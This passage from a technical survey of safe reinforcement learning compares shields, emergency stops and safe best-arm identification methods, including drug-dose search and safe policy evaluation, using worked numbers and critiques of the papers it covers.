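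At several stages of training, the researchers compared this method, assured Q-learning, with standard Q-learning in 100 test runs. The robot with the barrier reached the goal in all 100. The standard robot reached it in 49 runs, both after 20,000 training episodes and after 50,000. When both reached the goal, the robot with the barrier usually took fewer steps, although it kept farther from the obstacle. It probably kept this wide margin because the table divides the room into cells about 0.24 units wide, and one crash from anywhere in a cell removes the action that caused it for the whole cell.

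The comparison leaves out the two million earlier episodes in which the robot learned the barrier, 40 times as many as it used for the task. A standard learner given the same total number of episodes might have done equally well. However, the barrier does not depend on the reward, so the robot can reuse it for every task in the same room. Spread over 40 tasks, those two million episodes would add 50,000 to each.

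In theory, learning the barrier generally takes far less data than finding a policy that is nearly optimal from every state, but the robot needed only one good route from one corner.

### Emergency stops

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, restrict the states a learner may visit instead of its actions. When the learner leaves the approved states, an emergency stop ends the episode and the learner earns no more reward. A supervisor can trigger the stop, or a program can work out the approved states from recordings of a demonstrator. The recordings need to show only the states the demonstrator visited, so videos are enough.

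The program calculates the share of recordings in which each state appears and removes the rarest states until their shares add up to an allowance ξ. With 100 recordings and an allowance of 0.05, it can remove every state that never appears and five states that appear once each. If the shares are exact, the best remaining policy earns at most ξH less per episode than the demonstrator, where H is the number of steps and each step earns at most 1. Over 100 steps, the loss is at most 5 out of a possible 100.

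Removing states saves trials early on but can reduce reward permanently. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal, there are four actions, each episode lasts H = 100 steps, and the program cuts 400 states to 100. The leading term of a standard regret bound is √(H · states · actions · T), so the smaller set saves up to 200√T over T steps, while the permanent loss is up to 0.05T. These amounts are equal after 16 million steps, or 160,000 episodes. If the allowance is 0.01 instead of 0.05, they are equal after 4 million episodes. These figures leave out constants and a second term, so they reliably show only that the smaller set is better for short runs and worse for long enough ones.

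The bound also leaves out the recordings it requires. On a grid with 64 states, the proof needs about 5.9 million recordings to estimate the total share of removed states to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Ainsworth and colleagues found that, in practice, performance did not depend much on the number of recordings or the demonstrator's skill.

Their main test was a version of *FrozenLake*, in which a character crosses a slippery lake with holes in the ice. A fall normally ends the episode, but the researchers gave the character a 1% chance per step of climbing out, so escaping took 100 steps on average unless an emergency stop ended the episode first. This change favours their method. Across 100 trials, both Q-learning and an actor-critic algorithm learned much faster with emergency stops, with only slightly less final reward. In the best cases, learning was about ten times as fast. The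 researchers suggest continuing afterwards in the full environment to recover the lost reward.

An emergency stop saves time but does not prevent harm, because it acts only after the learner has left the approved states, for example after a robot has fallen to the bottom of a shaft.

### Blocking actions that can never be best

A designer can also block actions because they are useless. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) builds on earlier work that calls an action non-permissible if it can never lead to the best possible return, and extends the term to unsafe actions. The designer describes the combined set by hand, usually as ranges of features such as speed or distance, and the shield replaces any action in it. The shield needs no model or advance computation, and the paper reports safer and faster learning in three standard tasks.

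The designer has to know in advance which actions can never be best, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out. If the designer wrongly rules out the best action, it stays blocked however long the learner trains. The paper argues that its shields interfere as little as possible, but they don't meet Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of minimal interference, because they also block safe actions.

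To link safety with reward, Politowicz and colleagues assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, and they conclude that such an action can never be best. This doesn't follow if safe steps also earn negative rewards. Suppose an unsafe action ends the episode with a reward of −1, while the safe route takes ten steps at −0.5 each, with no reward at the end. The safe route then earns −5 in total, so by blocking the unsafe action, the shield lowers the total reward by four.

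### Shield thresholds in a grid world

Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded training in two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, the learner had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each tile. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. They tried shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which in effect set a minimum distance from the lava. Both led to high reward early in training, with few falls. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

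In the other grid, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. The shield had a threshold of zero and was designed for the worst moves the adversary could make. The shielded learner soon reached the goal regularly, while the unshielded learner never found a good way to avoid the adversary, earned little reward, and kept getting caught.

The learning curves leave out the cost of modelling each grid and computing its shield before training.

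In all these tests, the dangerous actions also reduced reward, because a collision or a fall lost points, wasted time or ended the episode. The restriction therefore removed few actions that would have increased reward. In the gravity task of Brorholt and colleagues, where dangerous actions brought high rewards, even a shield that used the true probabilities cut the final reward by about a third.

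### Finding the best drug without an overdose

The clearest proofs of a slow-down concern a learner that must identify the best safe action and stay safe while it searches. In the problem that Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study, a scientist compares several drugs. Both the effect and the toxicity of each drug grow in proportion to the dose, at unknown rates. The scientist knows one safe dose of each drug and wants to know which has the largest effect at its highest safe dose. The table uses values from one of their experiments, with a toxicity limit of 1:

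| Drug | Effect per unit of dose | Toxicity per unit of dose | Highest safe dose | Effect at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, any method that finds the best drug with error probability δ needs on average at least

(2/3) · log(1 / (2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + (θ\*/μ\*)² + (θᵢ/μᵢ)²) / Δᵢ²

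trials. The sum runs over all drugs except the best, θ is a drug's effect per unit of dose and μ its toxicity, the asterisk marks the best drug, and Δᵢ is the difference in effect at the highest safe doses. In an ordinary search for the best action, the numerator would be 1. The other two terms are the cost of finding out where each drug's safety limit lies. For the three drugs, they raise the sum from 7.8 to 17.9, so the minimum number of trials more than doubles.

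This lower bound applies even to a learner that may use any safe dose from the start. A real learner has to work its way up. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues goes through rounds, and in each round it does the following:

1. Test every remaining drug at the highest dose approved so far.
2. Use the results to approve a higher dose and to find a dose that is certainly too high.
3. Calculate the highest and lowest effect each drug could have at its safety limit.
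4. Drop any drug whose highest possible effect is below another drug's lowest.

Each round halves the permitted error. If all the estimates turn out exactly right, the starting dose is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the approved dose of drug A grows like this:

| Round | Trials per drug | Dose of A tested | Dose of A approved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 242 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1,072 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
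| 4 | 4,581 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Low doses provide little information because the effect is smaller than at high doses but the noise is just as large. The algorithm drops C after round 3 and B after round 4, and uses about 13,300 trials in total. A learner that knew all three limits in advance and followed the same schedule would need about 3,000.

The paper describes the algorithm as nearly optimal because its proven upper bound on the number of trials matches the lower bound, apart from constants, logarithms and a term that depends on the starting dose. That term is about 7,900 per drug when the starting toxicity is a tenth of the limit, compared with 14.75 for drug B in the sum above. The two bounds are therefore close only when the gap between the drugs is below about 0.02.

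In simulations with 5 to 20 drugs, the algorithm found the best drug in fewer trials than two earlier safe methods, and none of the three used an unsafe dose. The earlier methods used trials to find the highest safe dose of drugs that could not be the best.

Learning is harder if the scientist knows only that effect and toxicity never fall as the dose rises. A drug's effect could then jump just below its safety limit, and no trial at a lower dose would rule that out. To prove that a drug is inferior, the learner has to test it slightly above the limit, so Wang and colleagues allow toxicity to exceed the limit by a small margin during the search. Part of their proven bound on the number of trials grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin quadruples that part.

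### If only the final choice has to be safe

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, let the learner take unsafe actions while it searches. Only the action it finally recommends must be safe, and even that may exceed the limit by a small tolerance. The learner can then rule out each action in whichever way is easier, by showing that it is unsafe or that another safe action is better. The number of trials needed to detect a difference grows with its inverse square. With illustrative figures for three actions, and without constants:

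| Action | Value | Safety | Easiest thing to show | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best safe action | within the limit by 0.5 | it is safe | 4 |
| 2 | 0.02 below action 1 | over the limit by 0.5 | it is unsafe | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 below action 1 | over the limit by 0.02 | it is worse than action 1 | 4 |

A learner that first determined whether every action is safe would need 2,500 trials for action 3 alone. In a simulation with 100 actions, BESIDE, the method of Camilleri and colleagues, needed about half as many trials as a method that determined safety first.

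The learner still has to collect data on both value and safety. Trials that best show which action is more valuable may reveal little about safety, and vice versa. The paper constructs a case where a learner that plans its trials only around value needs on the order of 1/ε³ trials to reach an accuracy of ε, while BESIDE needs on the order of 1/ε². At an accuracy of 0.01, that is roughly a million trials compared with 10,000.

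In the hardest cases, finding the best safe action takes no more trials, up to logarithmic factors, than finding the best action with no safety requirement. The slow-down in the drug problem therefore comes partly from having to stay safe during the search. A learner that may use every valve setting can establish that setting 10 is unsafe after a handful of rounds, but about half of those rounds damage the plant. The paper leaves open how to extend its method to a learner that must stay safe throughout.

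### When the informative action is unsafe

A shield built from data can block the trials that would show that an action is safe. An unsafe action can also be the best source of information about other actions. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a linear problem with four actions. Two are nearly identical and give rewards of 2 and 1.99. A third gives no reward, but its results reveal the unknown weight that separates the other two. The safety limit lets the learner use this third action only at half strength. The noise stays the same, so each trial provides a quarter of the information it would at full strength.

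Both learners began with 800 rounds of forced exploration, a burn-in phase. The averages over ten runs were:

| Learner | Steps before it could name the best action | Share of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1,914.7 | 93.5% |
| Safe | 4,254.2 | 0% |

Restricting the learner to safe actions made the search about 2.2 times as long. The unrestricted learner took an unsafe action almost every time because that was the quickest way to learn.

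In this test, the best action was safe at full strength. When the best action is safe only up to a lower strength, the learner also loses some final reward if it has certified the action only up to part of that strength. The proof requires a burn-in long enough to keep this loss within the permitted error, and halving the permitted error makes the burn-in about four times as long. Shang and colleagues found that updating the safe strengths after the burn-in largely avoids the problem in practice, but their analysis does not cover these updates.

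### Data that no safe method can collect efficiently

In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) consider a learner that chooses which actions to sample and only has to estimate how much reward a given policy would earn. Each action also has a safety score. At every point, the learner's total expected safety score must be at least a fixed share, 1 − α, of what a trusted baseline policy would have scored. This limit is lenient because high scores earlier can offset low ones later.

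Even so, there are MDPs in which no method can both respect the limit and match the precision of the best unrestricted sampling plan at the usual rate. The proof uses a single state with three actions. The last two columns below assume that α is 10% and that the policy under evaluation picks each action a third of the time:

| Action | Safety score | Variance of the reward | Best share of samples without a limit | Best share with the limit |
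|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5.6% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 5.6% | 72% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 24% |

Almost all the uncertainty is about action 2, which has the lowest safety score. The learner can sample it in 24% of rounds only by taking action 1 in most of the others, even though it can already predict action 1's result well. It therefore needs 3.3 times as many samples for the same precision.

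In such problems, which Mukherjee and colleagues call intractable, the learner's estimate still becomes as accurate as anyone wants with enough samples, but it can't catch up with the unrestricted plan. Its excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, while the standard for efficient methods is n^(−3/2). After a million samples, the two rates differ by a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants.

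The paper excludes these cases by assuming that n exceeds a minimum that depends on α, the reward variances and how far the worst possible policy falls below the baseline. It states that a stricter limit raises this minimum, but in the printed formula the minimum falls as α gets smaller, so the condition calls for some caution.

Under this assumption, the SaVeR algorithm reaches the n^(−3/2) rate, measured against the best *safe* sampling plan. It keeps a running total of the safety score and runs the baseline policy whenever the total is below the required level. Otherwise, it explores for a limited number of episodes, then samples most often where its estimates are least certain. It requires the transition probabilities in advance. In simulations, it reduced the estimation error faster than other methods while meeting the safety requirement.
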